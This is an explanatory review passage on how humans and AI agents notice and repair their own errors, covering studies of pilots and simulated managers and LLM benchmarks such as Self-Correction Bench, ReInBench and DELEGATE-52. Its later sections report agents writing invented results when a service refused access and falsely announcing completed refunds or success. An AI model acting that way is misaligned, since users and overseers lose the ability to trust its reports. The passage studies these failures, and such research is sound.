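The reports are more informative about how crews noticed errors. Crew members made 31% of their detections through routine checks, 23% by seeing the direct result of an action, and 15% through checks prompted by suspicion. The aircraft's behaviour revealed another 14%, and an alarm revealed 13%. Crew members noticed the remaining 4% because a system blocked the incorrect action. For example, one first officer tried twice to enter a restriction into the flight computer before he realised he was in the wrong mode. Alexander's totals vary between tables, so small differences in these figures mean little.

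Routine checks mattered most for lapses, where they accounted for 47% of the crew's detections. A pilot who forgets to do something has no action to monitor and no result to wait for. In one case, the first officer distracted a captain who was climbing to 10,000 feet, and the captain forgot to level off. He would have noticed nothing strange about the climb until he or someone else next looked at the altitude.

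Routine checks accounted for no more than a tenth of the error detections in Allwood's statistics study. The students had to decide for themselves when to check and what to compare, and they had little to compare a result with. Pilots check particular settings at particular points in the flight and usually know what the reading should be, which may be why checking worked better for them.

Another of Alexander's results conflicts with the laboratory findings. Pilots caught 12 of their 24 knowledge-based mistakes themselves but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. Alexander had expected knowledge-based mistakes to be harder to notice, and in the second database condition they were. She suggests that pilots applying a familiar rule are confident and don't look for contrary evidence, while pilots working out something new are uncertain and keep checking. The explanation is plausible but rests on very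 few cases.

Experience also affects which errors people catch. Patel, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery at the edge of error*, compared how senior critical care doctors and residents (doctors still in training) handled errors in the laboratory and at work. Both groups made errors, detected them and recovered from them. The senior doctors were better at detecting errors that show only when several facts about a patient are combined. An overdose in a patient with kidney disease would be one example, because neither the prescription nor the blood test looks wrong without the other. The senior doctors also corrected errors as soon as they detected them. The residents mostly detected errors of procedure, made decisions more cautiously and recovered more slowly. These results fit Ohlsson's view that people need knowledge of a subject to notice errors in it.

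### Holding on to a first diagnosis

People running a complex system sometimes fail to notice an error for a long time, even when the evidence is in front of them. Woods found in 1984 that operators easily noticed their slips but needed an outsider to see that they had misdiagnosed the problem. Blavier and colleagues, who report this finding, attribute such failures to fixation, which means holding on to a first diagnosis despite contrary evidence.

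Fixation can begin when operators try to save effort. They can't watch every reading in a control room, so they use their diagnosis to decide which ones matter, and then mostly see the readings it led them to look for. Van Eekhout and Rouse observed the start of this process in 1981, when they had 36 marine engineers deal with faults in a simulated supertanker control room. According to Alexander, 26% of the 86 errors were wrong identifications of the fault. In another 13%, the engineer formed a hypothesis before observing the system fully. The engineers tended to accept a partial match between what they expected and what they saw, and didn't look for contradictory evidence.

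Hindsight makes fixation difficult to study in real disasters. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, avoided this problem by watching people work in simulated worlds. Their participants included 75 German and Austrian managers and more than 600 students from five countries. In the simulations, some ran a chocolate company in Vienna, while others advised the Moros, a semi-nomadic people in the Sahel, or commanded crews fighting forest fires. Dörner and Güss describe 24 errors, grouped by six steps of problem solving, from identifying a problem to evaluating the outcome.

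One team at the chocolate company correctly traced poor sales to a lack of orders and solved the problem. When a product later sold badly, the team assumed the same cause and took the same measures, but this time the company had too few sales representatives. The team looked only at information that resembled the earlier case because, as one member put it, they knew how sales worked. Dörner and Güss call this methodical rigidity, the repetition of a learned procedure after the conditions have changed.

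Another team advertised its chocolate as modern and kept doing so after its own market research showed that customers cared little about modernity. A team can also explain contrary evidence away. One team sold very little nut chocolate, even though demand was high and it had produced enough. It concluded that a competitor had made dealers better offers, but the real cause, shown in the production table, was that the factory had made no nut chocolate in the first half of the month.

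Some failures in the simulations did not involve a fixed diagnosis. One team advising the Moros was spraying insecticide against tsetse flies, which endanger the cattle. The fly count went from about 30,000 to 30,500 in a year, so the team decided the spraying had no effect and stopped it. But the spraying had been keeping the fly population nearly steady. The population then grew, with disastrous results for the herd. To interpret the count correctly, the team had to compare it with what it would have been without the spraying, which no reading showed.

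Other people didn't look at the results. One team spent heavily on a campaign to change the Moros' diet and never checked whether it had worked. The Moros did eat less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle. Dörner and Güss call this ballistic action, because the team treated its decision like a cannonball that can't be steered after firing. The team would have missed a failure in the same way.

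Dörner and Güss argue that the main cause of all these errors is the wish to feel competent, rather than any limit on people's ability to think. On their account, signs of failure make people anxious, and anxiety makes their thinking quicker and coarser. People then do whatever restores the feeling of competence, such as ignoring the bad news or working on something they know how to do. This would explain why intelligent managers didn't act on market research they had commissioned themselves.

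The evidence for this account is weak, however. Dörner and Güss inferred the motives from what people did and didn't test the explanation against others. They use the same motive to explain why some people gather too much information and others too little, so it's hard to say what behaviour would count against it. Some errors also have simpler explanations. The team that stopped spraying may just not have known how quickly flies multiply. The paper gives no frequencies, and because it is a catalogue of errors, it doesn't show how often people in the same simulations noticed they were wrong and recovered.

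### What a second person can notice

A newcomer may notice that a diagnosis is wrong because they haven't been using it to interpret the evidence. Sometimes the second person also has information that the first one lacks. As Alexander points out, if a pilot mishears an altitude from a controller, everything the pilot does afterwards is consistent with the altitude they think they heard. The controller knows the correct altitude and can see where the aircraft is. The other pilot, who heard the same instruction, may also catch the error.

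It is hard to establish how often other people catch someone's errors. They caught 16% of the errors in Sellen's diaries and 76% of those in Alexander's incident reports, but much of that difference comes from how errors got into the records. A 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues, cited by Blavier and colleagues, put the figure at about 30%. It found that outsiders were more likely to detect an error if they were experts in the field and were present when it occurred. Outsiders who detected an error were confident in their judgement, especially the experts.

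To catch someone else's error, a person must be able to see the work. Alexander found that the other pilot caught the error in 21.5% of the reports from highly automated aircraft, compared with 5.6% of those from conventional ones. She had expected the opposite, since each pilot in an automated aircraft can make entries in the flight computer without the other noticing. A possible reason for the result is that automated flight decks display the target altitude in more places, where both pilots can compare it with the instruction. But Alexander also considers the possibility that pilots in automated aircraft notice each other's errors so late that more of the errors end up in reports.

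Colleagues who have worked on a problem together from the start may share the same wrong diagnosis, as the chocolate teams did. Even when one of them disagrees, the others may not listen. Dörner and Güss describe a team of three who, after a long and bitter argument about strategy, agreed to settle future decisions by majority. When they discussed an advertising campaign, one member made a very good proposal and the other two rejected it. When he insisted, one of them reproached him for starting up again. He dropped the proposal, and the team made a bad decision.

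## Tests in which models are given errors to correct

Researchers who observe nurses or pilots can only estimate how many errors there were to catch. With a language model, they can put a known error into the context, let the model continue and see whether it corrects the error. They can then repeat the run with a single detail changed.

### Asking a model to review its own answer

In the first experiments on self-review, models reviewed their own answers, with poor results. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without external feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on arithmetic but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense.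 Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant enough for the model to switch from a right answer.

Earlier studies reported gains from self-review, but they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. In the revision formula, this sets detection to 1 and the spoiling of right answers to 0. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so it repaired about 35% of its errors once the correct answers had been used to identify them.

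The wording of the request also mattered. Llama-2's arithmetic score fell from 62% to 43.5% after a request to report any serious problems, but only to 58% after a request to verify the answer and explain. Some of the larger drop may have occurred because the first request suggested that there was a problem.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested whether models failed at finding errors or at repairing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first error, if any, in each. The best model, GPT-4, found the right step, or correctly reported that there was no error, in 53% of cases. On the four tasks that people marked, the errors were clear enough that the annotators, at least three per solution, almost always agreed, even without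 special expertise. When the researchers told models where the error was, accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that were already right.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors*, published in September 2025, reports that models still had trouble locating the first error in students' solutions, even when given a reference solution.

Since the experiments of 2023, reinforcement learning has produced reasoning models, which often correct themselves before they answer. Their advantage is clearest in tests in which researchers insert an error partway through a model's work.

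### Measuring the blind spot

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench measures the blind spot with three sets of problems. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 3 for 1 + 1. The second has 1,313 school arithmetic problems. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote a solution with an error at a chosen step and carried it through to a wrong answer. The third has 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with genuine errors that language models had made.

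Tsui gives each error to a model in two ways. In one, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong solution, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the wrong solution forms the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A second model judges whether the response reaches the right answer. The blind spot compares the two accuracies:

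blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. On the trivial questions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% when the error was its own. Its blind spot there was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

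Fourteen open models that answer without extended reasoning averaged 64.5%. Across the three sets, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%. Tsui tested few closed models because most don't let a user write the start of the reply.

The blind spot doesn't consistently grow or shrink as questions get harder. Claude Sonnet 4's was largest on the trivial questions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's was smallest on them, at 16%, and reached 79% on the hardest set.

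Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to roughly 7%. The table gives the average accuracy of the models without extended reasoning.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School arithmetic | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

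"But" and "However" also helped, though less. On school arithmetic they raised accuracy to about 60%.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one, meaning that they did better with their own errors than with a user's. After an error in its own reply, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 91% for DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's rate to 90%. In five of the six pairs Tsui compared, it brought the ordinary model above the reasoning model or within three percentage points of it. On these problems, most of the reasoning models' advantage seems to come from starting a check at all.

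As Tsui acknowledges, the comparison changes both whose message contains the error and the point from which the model continues. The model has to respond to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but an error in its own reply may come at the end of a finished answer, where the model is most likely to stop. The blind spot may therefore partly reflect how readily a model reopens an answer that looks complete.

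### Planted and natural errors

A planted error often contradicts what the model would have written itself. Such an error resembles a slip, because the model has the knowledge needed to detect it. A model's own errors are more likely to include mistakes, which come from gaps in knowledge that also keep the model from detecting them. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overestimate how well models correct their own errors.

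Tsui's results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. When the error was in the user's message, the model reached the right answer on 65% of the school arithmetic problems with planted errors. It did so on 18% of the harder problems, which contained real errors made by other models, and on 10% of problems from a separate mathematics collection, which contained its own uncorrected errors. Difficulty explains some of the fall but not all of it, since leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the last figure only to 12%.

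The last group is also a biased sample, because it leaves out any errors that the model caught and corrected while working. The model's detection rate for all its natural errors is probably higher than 10%, but the test can't show how much higher.

Tsui says that the 64.5% is a property of the experiment, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The experiment is useful because it can rule out lack of knowledge as the cause of a failure, as when a model corrects an error for a user but leaves the same error in its own answer. The effect also occurs with natural errors as well as artificial ones. Four models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on errors that PaLM 2 made in two of Tyen and colleagues' tasks.

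### How earlier errors affect later steps

In a long task, a model may have many of its own errors in the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect of these errors with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The context contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right in the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

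Accuracy in individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. If the model's total is 40 when it should be 45, and the next word is worth 7, then 47 counts as correct. So an early error didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy after an error-free history is lower than it was in the first turn, the length of the context caused the drop. If accuracy is lower still after a history of the same length with more errors, the errors caused the additional drop.

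Longer histories and errors in those histories both reduced accuracy. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than earlier, even when the history contained no errors. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning.

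Larger models may still show the effect because they are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains. This helps when the context contains correct examples of a task, but after a series of wrong totals, the most likely continuation may be another wrong total.

Self-conditioning can't cause the first error in a run, because the context doesn't contain any errors yet, but it makes further errors more likely. The argument that errors must compound assumes a constant error rate, but these results suggest that for some models the rate rises after the first error.

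When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn more independently. The researchers found that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. The models may therefore have avoided the errors without noticing them, which wouldn't help in a task where later work has to build on earlier results.

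Asking models to check their previous total before each step was less effective. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only because the running total contains everything the next step needs. An analyst who discarded the early part of a project would lose the reasons for later decisions.

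Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, were similar to self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker because they searched for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, which can happen for other reasons.

### Starting from another agent's failed attempt

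An agent's errors can also remain in its environment, for example as broken files. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by Letta, a company that builds agents, describes a test of how agents cope with both kinds of remaining errors. Letta first had GPT-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It then kept the failed runs and started stronger models from the state where each run had ended.

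The models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% when they started from the failed states. Some of this drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the second figure covers only tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed, and those were probably harder than average even from a clean start.

Letta also varied what the new agent received. Agents did best when they got only the altered files and settings, worse when they also got a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when they got the full list of actions. The full list shows what needs undoing, but it also fills the context with a failed approach. The agents may have continued that approach, much as models continued the wrong totals in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

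Claude Sonnet 4 came first on the original benchmark, with 34.8%, but third when the models started from states left by failed attempts. GPT-5 scored 20.2% on the original benchmark but came first from the failed states. *Recovery-Bench* concludes in its conference abstract that resilience to what failed attempts leave behind is distinct from performance in a clean setting. That is plausible, but a change of order among five models on one benchmark is limited evidence for it. The errors also came from a weaker model, so the test doesn't show how well an agent recovers from its own errors.

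### How an error message reaches the model

Sometimes a tool reports an error openly and the agent only has to respond correctly. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tests 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on these cases. The right response depends on the error. The agent should repeat the call if a service is briefly unavailable, fill in an argument if it is empty, and stop and tell the user if access requires a permission the agent lacks.

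In the first experiment, six models often responded wrongly to error messages in the tool's result, where agents normally find them. After a temporary failure, five of the six retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note in the user's message, the same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors.

The note also made Llama-3.1-8B keep calling the tool after errors that no further call could fix. Even when the note included "Do not call any tool again", the model stopped in none of 60 cases. When the message came in a new user turn after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. Llama-3.3-70B behaved similarly in the second experiment, stopping correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, 2% when a note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the failed call stayed in the context and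 the note followed in a new turn.

Keeping the record of a failure therefore helped here, whereas it did harm in Letta's test. But Letta's agents received a whole failed attempt with no explanation of what had gone wrong, while the Llama models received a single failed call and a note describing the failure and what to do next. Because of that guidance, the Llama experiments measure how well models follow advice about an error, not how well they diagnose one.

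In the third experiment, software had to recognise the errors itself and add the notes. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that plants tool failures, the software raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It gave the right guidance for only 30% of the explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 4% and none for the rest. An alternative that was always given the type of planted fault scored 17 to 19 points higher than the software.

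On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks with both visible failures and silently corrupted data, the software made no measurable difference. The reported changes, −1.1 and +0.5 points, are for the visible failures, so silent corruption doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The researchers suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change a long task's final state. The software also gave no guidance when a tool was missing, because it couldn't determine what the agent should do. It can't help with silent corruption because it relies on error messages, and corrupted data doesn't produce any.

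A small trial shows how a coding agent can replace a visible error with false results that look plausible. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access and write the results to a file. Without the software, it wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs with one Qwen3 model and 50% with another. With the software, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. The percentages are rough because each model was given only six tasks.

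*Same Error, Different Recovery* also summarises other tests from 2026. In one, by Chen and colleagues, models flagged a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared outside their own reasoning. This supports Tsui's finding that the source of an error matters. Panthi and Abdelfattah addressed silent tool failures by adding a message to the tool's result that named the problem and the tools that could fix it. This raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, but something other than the model had to detect the failure first.

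### Correct answers and false alarms

Self-Correction Bench contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. A model that discarded every answer and started again would do well on it. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and "Wait" makes it repair 80% of its errors, as in the school arithmetic results. Accuracy will rise only if the model spoils fewer than 4.2% of its right answers. If it repairs only 10% of its natural errors, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

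Tyen and colleagues included solutions without errors. They compared three checks: a single judgement of the whole solution, a separate judgement of each step, and a judgement of each step with reasoning. The more elaborate the check, the more often models reported errors in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional judgement is another chance to raise a false alarm. For example, if the chance were 5% at each step, a correct ten-step solution would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

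In these tests, researchers also choose in advance where the error is and when the model will meet it, whereas an agent on a long task has to decide when to check its work and which results to doubt. The figures don't show the rates for the strongest models of late 2026, because the strongest models that Tsui, Letta and Sinha and colleagues tested were from 2025, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* used only open models of moderate size.

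## Records of agents making, repairing and missing their own errors

Researchers have to read agents' traces afterwards to learn which errors they make in ordinary work and which of those they repair, because tests with planted errors can't show this. Duan and colleagues did this for ReInBench, the dataset in which agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help.

The dataset's 1,259 traces come from two existing benchmarks. In 986 of them, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 used a mouse and keyboard to operate a browser, spreadsheets and other desktop programs. In the other 273, an agent running on GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites.

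### Labelling errors and recoveries

For every error, the annotators looked for three points in the trace. Onset is the step where the error first appears. Recognition is the earliest step where the agent acknowledges the error or acts specifically to correct it. Recovery is the earliest step where the trace shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone, or that the agent has reached the goal by another route. Several failed attempts at a repair belong to the same error, but an error that returns after a successful repair counts as a new one.

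In one trace, an agent looking up flights on Delta's website meant to enter the airport code SEA. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed the code there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened Delta's site at step 8 to resume the search. This looks like a slip that was relatively easy to notice because the agent could see the result on the screen.

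Two language models annotated each trace independently. Three researchers then checked every annotation and reviewed the whole trace where the models had disagreed. The dataset still leaves out any error that both the models and the researchers missed. Plausible errors are hard for both agents and annotators to spot, so agents probably repair a smaller share of their errors than the figures suggest.

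### How many errors the agents repaired

The agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 errors on websites (32.8%). The last column of the table gives the average number of unrepaired errors per trace.

| Model | Traces | Errors | Repaired | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (desktop) | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
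| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (desktop) | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (desktop) | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (websites) | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but it made more errors to begin with, so it left slightly more unrepaired per trace.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per trace as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models may have made different errors on the same task, so some of this gap could come from the kind of error rather than the ability to repair it.

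The lower figure for websites doesn't show that errors there are harder to repair, because the website tasks used a different model and different agent software. Their traces also contain no screenshots, and the annotators could accept a recovery only if the text confirmed it, so they may have missed some.

The three desktop models also often repaired all their errors on different tasks. Among the shared tasks where at least one model repaired all its errors, exactly one model did so on 52.9% and all three did so on 7.8%. Each model attempted each task once, so chance probably explains some of the difference.

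All four models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The improvement between the two Claude models suggests that newer models would repair a larger share, but ReInBench can't show how much larger.

### How quickly they noticed

When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly. The median time from the start of an error to recovery was two steps in desktop tasks and three on websites. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. In desktop tasks, 73.3% of the errors that agents visibly recognised and repaired were fixed within two steps of being recognised. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps in desktop tasks and 48 on websites.

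These times come only from errors that the agents later repaired. Suppose an agent notices 60 of its 100 errors within one step and repairs them all, but never notices the other 40. The typical noticing time would be one step, because the 40 missed errors would be left out. The short times in ReInBench are therefore no evidence that agents notice most errors quickly.

The published rates also don't separate unnoticed errors from errors that an agent noticed but couldn't repair. Agents repaired 553 errors after visibly recognising them, so in the revision formula *d*, the share of errors detected, is at least 39% for the annotated errors. The real value may be well above that, because *d* also includes any errors that agents recognised but left unrepaired. It may also include some of the 172 errors repaired without visible recognition, since an agent can notice an error without writing that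 it has.

Agents repaired 76.0% of errors when they had already repaired one of the same type in the same trace, compared with 47.5% when the earlier repair was of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in the context led to more wrong answers, which would fit with this explanation because the contexts in their experiments contained errors but no corrections.

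But some types of error are easier to repair than others. If agents nearly always recover from typing in the wrong field but seldom from using a wrong file path, an agent that has recovered from typing in the wrong field will usually recover the next time it does so, even if it learned nothing from the first error.

### Repaired errors and completed tasks

In the 727 traces with errors included in this comparison, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every annotated error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. These rates may understate the value of partial repair, because a trace with partial repair must contain at least two errors, while a trace with no repair may contain only one. The traces with partial repair may therefore come from harder tasks, or from runs that had gone wrong in more ways.

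The same problem affects the 60.0% figure. Easy tasks give agents fewer chances to make errors, and those errors are easier to repair, so complete repair and success would be correlated even if repair contributed little. To measure the effect of repair, researchers would have to compare the same run with and without it.

In 40% of the traces with complete repair, the agent still failed the task, perhaps because it made an error that nobody annotated or stopped before it had finished. In about a fifth of the traces with no repair, the agent completed the task despite its errors.

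### Longer tasks

Most ReInBench tasks limit the number of steps in which an agent can make mistakes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately made tasks longer and recorded when agents began to fail. They collected more than 3,100 traces from agents running on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in their HORIZON benchmark. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

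The researchers defined a task's length as the fewest useful actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. This measure doesn't depend on the agent's behavior, so clicking the same broken button 50 times doesn't make a task longer. The researchers lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as extra permission checks, or by joining several independent tasks.

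As tasks were extended, success held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on websites and after more in operating systems and databases. With simulated robots, even a small extension caused a steep fall. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, describes a similar overall pattern, with failures compounding nonlinearly as tasks get longer.

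A slow decline in success followed by a sharp drop suggests that errors become more frequent, or harder to repair, as the task goes on. If every step carried the same risk of a fatal error, success would fall fastest at the beginning and then level off. The evidence is weak because one extension of the task can add several steps, and the number varies between domains.

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven overlapping types. Agents misread their environment, misunderstood instructions, made false assumptions or planned badly. They also overlooked instructions that were still in the context, lost information that no longer fit there, or carried earlier errors forward. The researchers conclude that planning errors and forgetting dominate in long tasks.

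Two examples show how an unnoticed error can spread to later steps. One agent issued an invalid command that failed without a message, treated it as a success and ran further commands that depended on it. In a database task, an early table left out the filter that excludes deleted records. Every later analysis used that table, so all the results were too high.

The percentages for each type deserve less weight than the examples. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked it on 40 failed runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 between the model's labels and one person's, but only 0.61 between two people's. The paper also gives more than 3,100 as the total number of runs in one place and as the number of failed runs in another.

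### Damage that builds up in documents

Agents can also introduce errors into files that people will keep using. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage by asking models to make an edit and then reverse it, which meant they didn't need to know the correct result of every edit. In one case, a model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both correctly, the final ledger matches the original.

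The test, DELEGATE-52, chains ten such pairs, for a total of 20 edits. It covers 52 professional fields, from crystallography to music notation. After 20 edits, the documents from the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost an average of 25% of their similarity to the originals. Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50%.

The 25% is a drop in score, not a count of wrong words. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content and compares it with the original, weighting some parts more than others. In a recipe, ingredients and method count for 40% each and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 can severely lower the score, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams has no effect.

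In most rounds the models returned the document almost intact, but in a few the score fell by 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large losses accounted for about 80% of the total damage. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had had at least one, compared with 55% of GPT-5.4's. A user who checked only a few early edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%) but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

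Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations are probably harder for a user to notice than deletions, because a ledger missing half its entries is visibly shorter, but a wrong amount doesn't stand out.

The design also gave models little chance to find old errors. Each edit took place in a new session, where the model saw the current files and the instruction but not the original document. The model could detect a wrong amount already in the ledger only if it conflicted with something else, such as a total. The test therefore mainly measures how often models make errors and fail to catch them before returning the file.

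Four GPT models scored 6 points lower on average when they had tools to read files, write them and run code, although GPT-5.4 lost only about 3. They could have used code to make small, exact changes, but they often rewrote files by hand. Longer documents also made the damage worse. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000.

Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues point out that models do best in fields where a program can check the result, which are also the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Newer models did much better overall. GPT-4o ended at 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, ended at 71.5%.

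Microsoft's later post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users get what they need. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking results and using specialised tools. That is plausible, since the researchers' own tool software was basic, but the post gives no measurements from such systems.

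### How agents halt

An agent that notices an error doesn't always recover from it. In one of the HORIZON examples, a click on a web page failed and the agent repeated the same click for several steps. The agent received external feedback after every attempt but didn't use it to choose another action. Loops like this often continue until the software reaches a limit and ends the run.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), in which models control a robot by writing code, shows how often newer models end a run themselves. The researchers told the agents to declare themselves done when they had completed the task or couldn't go on. OpenAI's Astra did so in 96% of 75 attempts. Claude Opus did so in 84% with one set of agent software and 72% with another, so halting depends on the software as well as the model.

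A limit on run length can also stop an agent before it completes a slow recovery. ReInBench counts any error that remains at the end of the trace as unrepaired, whether the agent had given up or would have repaired it ten steps later. Some repairs took dozens of steps, so a longer limit might have raised the repair rate, but agents might also have spent more time in loops.

Some agents keep going after they have met their goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines agents that move around and handle objects. In its tests, InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report success in 201 of them, mostly moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes. Carrying on can also undo finished work. For example, an agent that has logged in to a website might then click a link that logs it out.

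Other agents give up early. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the public benchmark tau2-bench, with agents powered by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 753 of the failures, the agent used its last message to admit that it couldn't finish, transfer the customer to a person or ask whether to proceed.

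Handing a task back is often the right response, for instance when the agent lacks permission to do what the customer wants. But tau2-bench scores these runs zero, the same as runs in which the agent falsely announces a refund. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem in benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

Agents can also stop without any message. Advani found 3,120 such runs in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as sending email and making payments. The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the count is weak evidence about current agents. Advani also reports that 75.8% of failed AppWorld runs ended in a false claim of success, but this figure leaves out the silent runs because it covers only 1,879 runs in which the agent recorded an outcome.

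### False reports of completed work

An agent can include a plausible error in a report because it has no sign that anything is wrong. When it falsely claims to have completed work, though, its own records may contradict the claim. In the customer-service conversations, for example, agents told customers they had issued refunds that were not in the database.

Advani counted 616 of these false successes in tau2-bench, or 36% of the failures and 6% of all conversations. They made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also act on the system and check what had happened. The telecom rate may have been lower because the customer could immediately contradict a false claim. But telecom differs from the other two domains in other ways, and Advani says that testing this explanation would require more domains like telecom.

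Advani identified false successes by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" in the last message. People who read 200 of the failures agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases. Language models did much worse at telling false successes from real ones. Given one false and one real success, the best model would have ranked the false one as more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to take confident closing messages as evidence of success.

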